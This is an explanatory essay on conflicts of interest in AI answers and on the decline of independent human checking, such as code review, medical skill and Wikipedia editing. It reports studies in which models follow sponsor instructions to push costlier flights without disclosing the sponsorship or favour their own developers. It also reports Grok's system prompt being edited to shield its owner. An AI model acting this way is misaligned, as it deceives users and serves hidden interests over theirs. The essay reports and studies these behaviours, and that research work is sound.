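In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort", according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026). In January 2026, the company announced that it would test adverts. It promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts would be labelled, stay separate from the answers and never influence them, and that during the test they would not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. The American test began on 9 February for adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

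OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported in October that the programme reached 89 countries and that, by OpenAI's figures, it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In February OpenAI was already planning to extend adverts to sensitive subjects later, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March. Allowing adverts for health products is different from allowing adverts beside conversations about health, and a user who wants to know which she might see has to keep up with the changes.

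Other companies have made different choices about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed official documents in May and found that most adverts in AI services were clearly labelled. Microsoft was placing adverts in Copilot's search answers, and Meta reserved the right to use people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts on its other platforms. Anthropic decided to keep Claude free of advertising, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no current plans for adverts in the Gemini chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. Google does sell adverts in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

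Altman has promised not to accept money to influence ChatGPT's answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. If a company did accept such money, its models would not reliably protect users. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants. Their standing instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring certain sponsored airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models rarely misrepresented the flights, but GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98 percent.

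These simulations show what models would do under such instructions, not what ChatGPT does now. Users also have a simple defence, at least for flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes a sponsored flight's higher price obvious, but someone choosing health insurance may not know which columns to ask for.

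Rival developers share this incentive only in part. Two chatbots with different sponsors might recommend different products, and the disagreement would alert the user. But no advertiser pays for advice to buy nothing, so both chatbots might still favor buying something, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal that bias.

### Answers about the developer

A developer also has an interest in what its chatbot tells people about the company itself. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their own developers. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had other models score how favourable each response was. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own company, allowing for some models being more favourable in general and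 some stories being milder. On the resulting scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 would mean that a model always defended its own company and always condemned the others.

xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most extreme examples, a user gave Grok 4.3 an article about Grok looking up the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, and asked whether to treat xAI differently. The reply called the behaviour "a transient reasoning quirk" and recommended no change.

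The favouritism can also affect questions that aren't about the company. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested models with a user who was choosing between two jobs and asked for research on whether interesting work matters. One research paper can be used to argue that a dull job can become more interesting. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50 percent of answers when the dull job was at Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models first.

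The two studies agree about Anthropic and Google. They disagree somewhat about OpenAI, but Finke and Casper's figure for OpenAI was small. Both also found biases that nobody could detect from a single answer. For example, a user who got the paper about dull jobs would not know that it appears three times as often when Anthropic is hiring.

Nobody knows the cause of the bias. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained its models to protect it, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by using text that its employees wrote. A model might also have developed the bias by itself. In its published guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude not to privilege the company's interests, but also to be cautious about damaging its reputation. The newest models were the least biased at all four companies, which could be due to real progress, coincidence or newer models recognising tests more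 often.

In this case a second opinion does help. OpenAI gains nothing when ChatGPT excuses a scandal at xAI, so a user who asks about xAI should use another company's chatbot. But both studies compare each company with its rivals, so they can't detect a bias that favors all the companies equally. If every model put the chance of an AI stock-market crash ten points too low, whichever company the user mentioned, Betley and colleagues' test would record no bias. The developers all gain if people believe that AI is reliable and worth paying for, and shared interests like this one should worry users most.

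### An owner who changes the answers

A newspaper owner who wants to change the paper's coverage has to persuade or replace editors, who may resign and talk to other newspapers. A chatbot's owner can affect every conversation at once by having someone add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

The best-documented cases involve Grok. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. The company removed the instruction. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts.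 In July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. xAI then instructed the model to rely on independent analysis.

An AI owner's interests can be political as well as commercial. According to a *New York Times* investigation published in September 2025, Musk publicly promised to fix Grok's answer after it named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Soon afterwards, Grok instead named low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

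Outsiders found most of these changes because they could read the instructions or watch the model search. If a company changed its model's views through training, outsiders would have no written instruction to find. But rival owners have different politics, so comparing the model's answers with a second chatbot's is a real check here too.

### Where the incentive points away from the truth

Developers also have strong commercial reasons to be accurate. A programmer who gets faulty code from one company's model will quickly try another's. Businesses can measure an AI system's errors on their own records, and a bank that found too many would cancel its contract. When customers can check answers like this, the profit motive is a reason to believe the answers, just as a mechanic's need for repeat customers is a reason to believe the mechanic.

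This protection depends on someone noticing the error. The table shows how it varies with the question.

| Question | Where the developer's interest points | Would the user notice a wrong answer? | Do rival developers share the interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does this code crash? | Toward the truth | Usually, within minutes | Yes, which helps |
| Is my business plan any good? | Toward praise | Only after losing money, if then | Yes |
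| Which insurance policy should I buy? | Toward a sponsor, if the company sells its answers | Seldom | Partly |
| How serious was this scandal at the chatbot's developer? | Toward excuses | Almost never | No |
| Can I rely on AI for medical advice? | Toward yes | Seldom | Yes |

The business plan and the question about medical advice are the worst cases, because the user is unlikely to notice an error and the other companies have the same interest. The woman's question about the herbal remedy is less worrying. No developer gains by telling her that a dangerous combination is safe, unless it sells adverts for herbal remedies or she has shown that she hopes for a yes. For most questions about medicine, history or physics, the developer has no stake in any particular answer, and a user who dismissed all the answers because the company wants to make money would be ignoring good evidence.

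Human experts have interests too. A surgeon earns more by operating, and Goldman notes that researchers across a whole field may exaggerate their findings to win funding. Patients accept this partly because doctors work for many different employers. An insurer would rather avoid the operation, a physiotherapist would rather treat the patient instead, and a researcher could make her name by showing that the operation doesn't work. AI developers also compete, but only a few are large, and none of those would profit from showing that people should use chatbots less. Journalists and academics might, so their criticism deserves more weight on that subject than another developer's reassurance.

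### What would remove the doubt

Disclosure helps a little. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 percent of its answers about job offers from Anthropic, which warned those users. But users can't tell from a disclosure how far to discount the answer, and disclosure doesn't stop the bias. Medical journals have long made authors declare their funding. Even so, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding, though some of those results will be favourable because the drugs worked.

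It is better to keep the money away from whoever makes the judgement. Cochrane doesn't allow industry to fund its reviews, according to *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, which found that analyses without industry support used better methods on average. OpenAI's separation is weaker. EconoTimes reports that one system chooses the adverts and another writes the answers, which should prevent an advertiser from buying a particular sentence. But the same company runs both and earns more when the adverts do well. If it noticed that certain kinds of answer led to more clicks, this design wouldn't stop it from training the model to give more of them.

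A non-commercial system, such as the language model Apertus that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has no advertisers to please. Such a system could still flatter users if its makers trained it on users' ratings, and a government that paid for it might have interests of its own. But it could be useful even if it were slightly less accurate than the best commercial models. On a question where all the companies would gain from the same answer, agreement from a system whose makers wouldn't gain from it could be stronger evidence than agreement from another company's chatbot.

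The most direct remedy is to test whether the systems' errors favour their developers. If a developer's interest has no effect, the errors should help the company about as often as they hurt it. Suppose testers collect 100 wrong answers to questions in which the developer has a stake. If 52 favour the developer, there is no sign of bias, but 65 or more would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand such tests. To detect bias from an interest that all the developers share, the testers would have to compare the answers with facts established independently, such as hospital records of how often AI advice turned out to be wrong. Someone other than the developers would also have to pay the testers.

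## Will enough independent human experts remain to check AI systems?

Comparing AI advice with hospital records takes money, but it also takes doctors who can tell which advice was wrong. Most of today's specialists learned their skills before chatbots existed. The worry is that AI will gradually wear down the supply of such people in four ways:

1. Skill. Experts who rely on AI practise less and lose some of their ability, and beginners who rely on it never fully acquire it.
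2. Training. Employers give beginners' work to AI, so fewer people become experts.
3. Independence. The remaining experts consult the same AI systems, so they tend to miss the errors those systems make.
4. Capacity. AI systems produce more work than the remaining experts have time to examine.

Marchal and colleagues warn that human peer review of AI agents' work could eventually become obsolete. Small declines in how much experts examine and how many errors they notice would also compound. Suppose experts examine 90 percent of an AI system's output and notice 60 percent of the errors in what they examine, so they catch 54 percent of all errors. If they later examine 70 percent and notice 45 percent, they will catch only about 32 percent. The share of errors they catch will have fallen by more than two-fifths, even though neither of the other two figures will have fallen by more than a quarter.

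### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

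The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. Workload is a more plausible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busy doctors may look less carefully, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long they spent looking. The doctors found about as many cancers and advanced adenomas as before, though these were too rare for the comparison to show much.

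*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A later Norwegian trial tested for this effect and did not detect it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

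| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The differences between the first and last columns could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which might have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, but not with a fall of 31 percent, the Polish estimate for adenomas.

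Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the effect may wear off after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish case is more relevant to checking AI, because doctors who check a system will usually be working with it too. Patients could still be better off overall with the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with such software and 36.7 percent without it. Losing unaided skill would hurt patients mainly when the software failed and nobody noticed.

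### Beginners

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a code library none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27 and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults (debugging), which is the skill people need to check AI-written code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which is probably how they learned.

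Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The experiment also lasted about an hour and didn't test anyone later. But the finding goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work.

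Other experiments have had mixed results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that computer science students did better on a task with AI but remembered less 48 hours later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which GPT-4 raised scores in mathematics practice by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17 percent. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, includes one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised unaided exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. In another experiment from the survey, students with AI did better on the exercise but learned no more than the others.

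So AI doesn't always prevent learning. The risk is greatest when AI does the part of the work that would have taught a beginner something, and beginners with deadlines have good reason to use it that way.

### Fewer beginners

Even a beginner who would use AI well needs a job to learn in. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University track young workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. One would expect this if employers were giving beginners' tasks to AI.

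Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely. Employers might therefore have shifted toward hiring experienced people even without chatbots. The two explanations are hard to separate because both changes affected the same jobs within a few years. The cause matters less to the supply of experts than whether the gap lasts, but it affects the remedy, since restricting AI wouldn't bring back jobs lost to remote work.

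If fewer people joined a profession, the number of experts would fall slowly. Suppose people work for 40 years and the same number join each year. If the number joining fell by a fifth, the profession would be only 5 percent smaller after ten years, and it would have as many people with at least ten years' experience as before. The shortage of senior people would begin in the second decade, and replacements would then take another ten years to train.

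### Reviewers who ask the same systems

Experts can lose independence much faster, because a reviewer can start using a chatbot overnight. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in peer reviews at several AI conferences. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 75,000 reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference, and classed 21 percent as entirely AI-written. Pangram benefits from publicity about AI text, and AI researchers probably use chatbots more than reviewers in other fields. Some reviewers may also have reached their own verdicts and used a chatbot only to write them up.

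Adding reviewers helps much less if they all let the same chatbot form their verdicts. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a certain error. If they work independently, the error will get past all three 12.5 percent of the time. If they all rely on one chatbot that has the same 50 percent chance and gives each of them the same answer, the error will get past them half the time. The risk is worse if the author wrote the paper with that chatbot, since any remaining mistakes are likely to be ones it misses.

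The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described a broader version of this problem in *Nature* in 2024. In a Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, they compare it to planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one disease. They distinguish two kinds of scientific monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists increasingly study the questions that AI tools answer well. In a monoculture of the knower, AI tools replace people with different backgrounds, who might have noticed one another's false assumptions. Scientists might not notice either loss, because they could mistake the questions that suit AI for all the questions there are, or assume that a tool has no point of view.

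Messeri and Crockett based this argument on scientists' proposals for using AI and did not measure whether research had become narrower. But the argument fits Wright's view that a group catches more errors when its members bring different critical viewpoints. It also fits the finding that different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

### More work than people can read

Software companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI, so they best show what happens to the people who check that work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The paper counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests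 between January 2024 and April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that were merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

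The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would quickly undo changes that broke the product. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found. Suppose developers make 100 changes, of which 10 are faulty, and undo four of the faulty ones. Later they make 200 changes, of which 40 are faulty, and undo eight. The revert rate is 4 percent both times, but the number of undiscovered faults has risen from 6 to 32. He and colleagues had no data on security holes, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, since lenient reviewers will merge bad changes too.

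Less human review isn't necessarily worse review. Human reviewers commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on similar changes by the same developers, and AI tools may have caught faults that tired people would have missed. The company was also unusual in that it didn't limit what developers could spend on AI.

Elsewhere, people seem to still review code but comment on it less. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in a typical software project almost no changes were merged without review, and that skipping review of AI agents' changes was becoming less common. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for changes that used AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. This doesn't prove that reviewers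 are less careful, since cleaner code would need fewer comments, but it does show that a formal record of human review is weaker evidence than it looks, much as a journal's name was for the Surgisphere papers.

### How shared knowledge could run down

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar built a mathematical model in 2026 of how accurate AI could erode what people collectively know. It rests on four main assumptions:

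1. A good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case, and each makes the other more useful.
2. When people work to understand their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge. They don't take this benefit to others into account when deciding how hard to work.
3. AI gives advice about the particular case, which replaces some of that work.
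4. General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.

For example, a doctor who investigates a patient's strange reaction to a drug may discover a side effect and report it. If an AI system tells her which drug to use instead, her patient does just as well, but other doctors learn nothing. In the model, if the AI is accurate enough and people cut back their own efforts sharply in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice about the case at hand. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this loss of general knowledge less likely.

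The model shows that the worry is coherent even if AI gives good advice. But it can't show how likely a collapse is, because nobody has measured how much less people investigate when they have AI. The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. If AI systems also discover general facts, or report the side effects they come across, they could replace much of the knowledge that people stop producing. People would still need some way to tell whether those discoveries were right.

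### What experts still catch, and what AI helps them catch

Independent experts can still find serious problems in work by advanced AI systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please about their own topics. But these authors had already worked through the questions themselves, so they had something to compare the agents' work with, unlike a reviewer who had learned the subject by asking an AI system.

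AI can also make checkers more productive. In December 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues described a tool based on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published papers about AI. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. Peer reviewers had missed these mistakes. Confirming a suspected mistake is also far quicker than searching a whole paper for one. If every journal used such a tool, human research might be better checked than ever. Checking AI's own work this way is riskier, because a model that grades another model tends to overlook mistakes they both make.

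AI may also help people take on harder work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37 percent described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and a developer doing such work may be less able to spot AI's mistakes in it.

The philosopher Schliesser argues that AI will make real experts more valuable (*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, 2026). He starts from the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools present right and wrong answers with the same complete certainty. When an AI doesn't show how it reached an answer, a very skilled person is needed to check it, so demand for such people should grow as AI produces more of these answers. A second AI system could do some of the checking, but people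 would then have to maintain and test that system.

Schliesser is probably right about the demand for experts. But there may still be too few of them, because companies that badly need senior engineers may be unwilling to train junior ones. Training costs money now, and in ten years the engineer may be working for a competitor. Schliesser also expects checking to become harder and more expensive once AI has solved the easy problems, so the same number of experts could check less.

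### How much of the chain has been shown?

| Link | Evidence so far | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Experts lose skill | Unsettled: one study found a drop and one trial did not | Months |
| Beginners learn less | Shown in some experiments, mainly when AI does the work for them | Mostly short experiments |
| Employers train fewer people | Young workers' employment has fallen behind in exposed jobs, but the cause is disputed | A few years so far; decades for the full effect |
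| Experts become less independent | Many reviewers use AI; that they miss the same errors as a result is an inference | Since about 2023 |
| Experts can't keep up | Shown at one software company, with weaker signs elsewhere | 2024 to 2026 |

Nobody has followed a profession through all of these steps, so the claim that AI will leave too few independent experts is still a prediction. The immediate threat is to the time and independence of existing experts. A shortage of experts would come later and might go unnoticed for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI use show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

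Professions could find out sooner by regularly testing people without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The qualifying rounds appeared to admit people who had used AI to support their practice and exclude those who had used it to replace their practice, although both groups could produce equally good work with AI. A medical school or software company could run a similar test, and laypeople could learn from the results whether the people who sign off on AI's work could still find a mistake in it.

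## What happens to Wikipedia's editors when AI systems answer the questions?

The volunteers who check Wikipedia's articles need no degree, and most use pseudonyms. Wikipedia can't examine them and turn away those who fail, as a medical school can with its graduates, so it is a good test of how well checking works without credentials. It also faces a threat that hospitals don't. Nearly all its editors must have been readers first, and people who get their answers from AI have less reason to visit the site and start correcting it.

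### How an edit gets checked

Wikipedia's central rule is that any claim someone might challenge needs a citation to a reliable published source. An editor can correct a date in an article about a battle without being a historian, by opening the cited book and seeing that it gives a different date. Because editors check whether an article matches its sources, a mistake in a respectable source will usually get through. For medical claims, editors are supposed to prefer reviews of the evidence to single new studies, which should keep out many findings that later fail to replicate.

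Suppose a visitor changes the year of the battle from 1746 to 1764.

1. The software saves the change in the article's public history, along with the time, the account and the exact words that changed. Any editor can restore the earlier version in seconds.
2. A program called ClueBot NG scores the change for signs of vandalism and undoes the most obvious cases. It would probably miss a swapped date.
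3. Volunteer patrollers look through a live list of recent changes, which software can sort by how suspicious each one looks.
4. Editors who follow the article see the change on their watchlists, and one of them may own the book.
5. If the visitor puts the wrong date back, the editors are supposed to settle the matter on the article's talk page by comparing sources.
6. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers, can block the visitor's account or protect the page so that new accounts can't change it.

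Wikipedia does best on independent checking and public evidence. Anyone can see who challenged a sentence and how the argument ended, which few journals allow for peer review. Wikipedia is weaker on answerability, because editors can trace an error to an account and correct it, but the person behind the account can often open another.

### How well the checking has worked

The best-known evidence on Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005, when *Nature* sent specialists pairs of articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the specialists found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article compared with three. *Britannica* rejected the method, and the articles have changed so much since then that the result is little evidence of their accuracy today.

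Studies show that Wikipedia's editors removed obvious damage quickly but subtle errors much less reliably. Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated in 2007 that editors repaired 42 percent of damage before more than about one reader had seen it. The philosopher P. D. Magnus then added small false claims to articles about dead philosophers and removed any that survived for 48 hours. Editors caught only between a third and a half of the claims within that time. In 2005, a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for about four months.

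Software does a lot of the work of undoing vandalism on Wikipedia. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied periods in 2011 when one such program, ClueBot NG, was out of action. Editors still undid the vandalism eventually, but they took nearly twice as long.

### Where the readers went

AI developers depend heavily on what the editors write. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Wikipedia supplied about 3 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many AI systems also look up Wikipedia articles when answering questions. Pew Research Center reports that bots of all kinds viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025.

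In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8 percent compared with the same months of 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the Foundation found the drop after investigating a surge of apparently human visits around May, which turned out to come from bots designed to escape detection.

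There is no comparable figure for 2026 because the Wikimedia Foundation improved its bot detection again in June and can't recount earlier years by the new method, since it regularly deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy. The Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), published in November, confirms that human readership is still falling, particularly among people who arrive from search engines. An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23 percent between 2022 and 2025.

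The strongest evidence that AI summaries keep people away from websites comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen. In early 2026, they recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that hid Google's AI Overviews from randomly selected participants. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell 39.8 percent. Users who saw the summaries didn't rate their searches any better. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks.

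Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a search result after 15 percent of searches without an AI summary and 8 percent of searches with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary only about 1 percent of the time.

Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that American desktop users visited an outside website from 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches, between October 2024 and July 2025. The comparison exaggerates how many visits websites lose, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that don't need a website, such as drafting a letter. Reference sites also got a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

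The best estimate for Wikipedia is smaller. Google made AI Overviews standard for American users in May 2024, but not yet in Germany or France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German and French versions. By the end of the year, the summaries had reduced English visits by about 5 percent, or 100 million a month. The effect where a summary appeared was probably much larger, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes how the researchers measured referrals.

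AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The essay in The Signpost argues that younger people have moved to short videos and fragments, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". A lost visit also doesn't mean that someone has learned less. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation said in Observer's *At 25, Wikipedia Navigates a Quarter-Life Crisis in the Age of A.I* (2026) that more people than ever may be getting Wikipedia's knowledge, because other services now pass it on.

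### Do fewer readers mean fewer editors?

Someone who reads Wikipedia's content through a chatbot can't edit the article there. Suppose one reader in 10,000 corrects a wrong date on an obscure page. If the page has 1,000 readers a month, the mistake will last ten months on average. If readership falls by a fifth, it will last twelve and a half months. About 10,000 readers will see the mistake in either case, but AI systems will have two and a half more months to repeat it to people who never visit the page.

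The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors across its projects has also fallen for another year, with particularly steep drops in new accounts and in editors of Wikipedias in emerging languages. Two sister projects, the image library Commons and the database Wikidata, had some growth.

It is much less clear that AI caused the decline, which began long before ChatGPT. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and found that editing peaked around 2007. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, edits to policy pages dropped by 22 percent relative to edits to articles, and edits to the discussions of those pages dropped by 25 percent. But they found little sign of a lasting change in the trends, and more newcomers than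 expected joined the talk pages.

These results are reassuring only about the balance between writing and discussion. Reeves and colleagues used article editing as their baseline, so they would have found no effect if ChatGPT had reduced every kind of editing equally. Their data also end a few months after search visits started to fall in 2025.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) used a baseline better suited to detecting a loss of editing. Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia entries and compared them with popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. If ChatGPT replaces Wikipedia, the articles it can imitate well should lose the most views and edits. Those articles lost views relative to the others. They also seemed to lose edits relative to the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance and arose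 mostly because editing of the other articles increased. Lyu and colleagues suggest that contributors may react more slowly than readers.

The work has also become more concentrated. Reeves and colleagues found that the most active 1 percent of editors were making a growing share of the edits in almost every area they studied. The share of active editors who discussed policy pages fell from a peak of about 7 percent to 0.8 percent in June 2025. A small group of editors can check a great deal, but it is likely to notice fewer kinds of mistake, and Wikipedia would lose more if a few of them burned out.

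### Why Stack Overflow fell faster

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, shows how far contributions can fall. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, users posted about 2.18 million questions in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the busiest month, March 2014.

The site had lost more than a third of its yearly questions before ChatGPT existed. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content make it impossible to blame AI alone. But a 92 percent fall between 2022 and 2025 is hard to explain without AI.

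The difference is most likely due to why people contribute. A programmer posts a question because she wants an answer, so she has no reason to post once a chatbot has given her one, which she can test immediately by running the code. A Wikipedia editor already knows the fact or has found it in a book. She adds it because she enjoys the work or wants the article to be right, and ChatGPT gives her no reason to stop.

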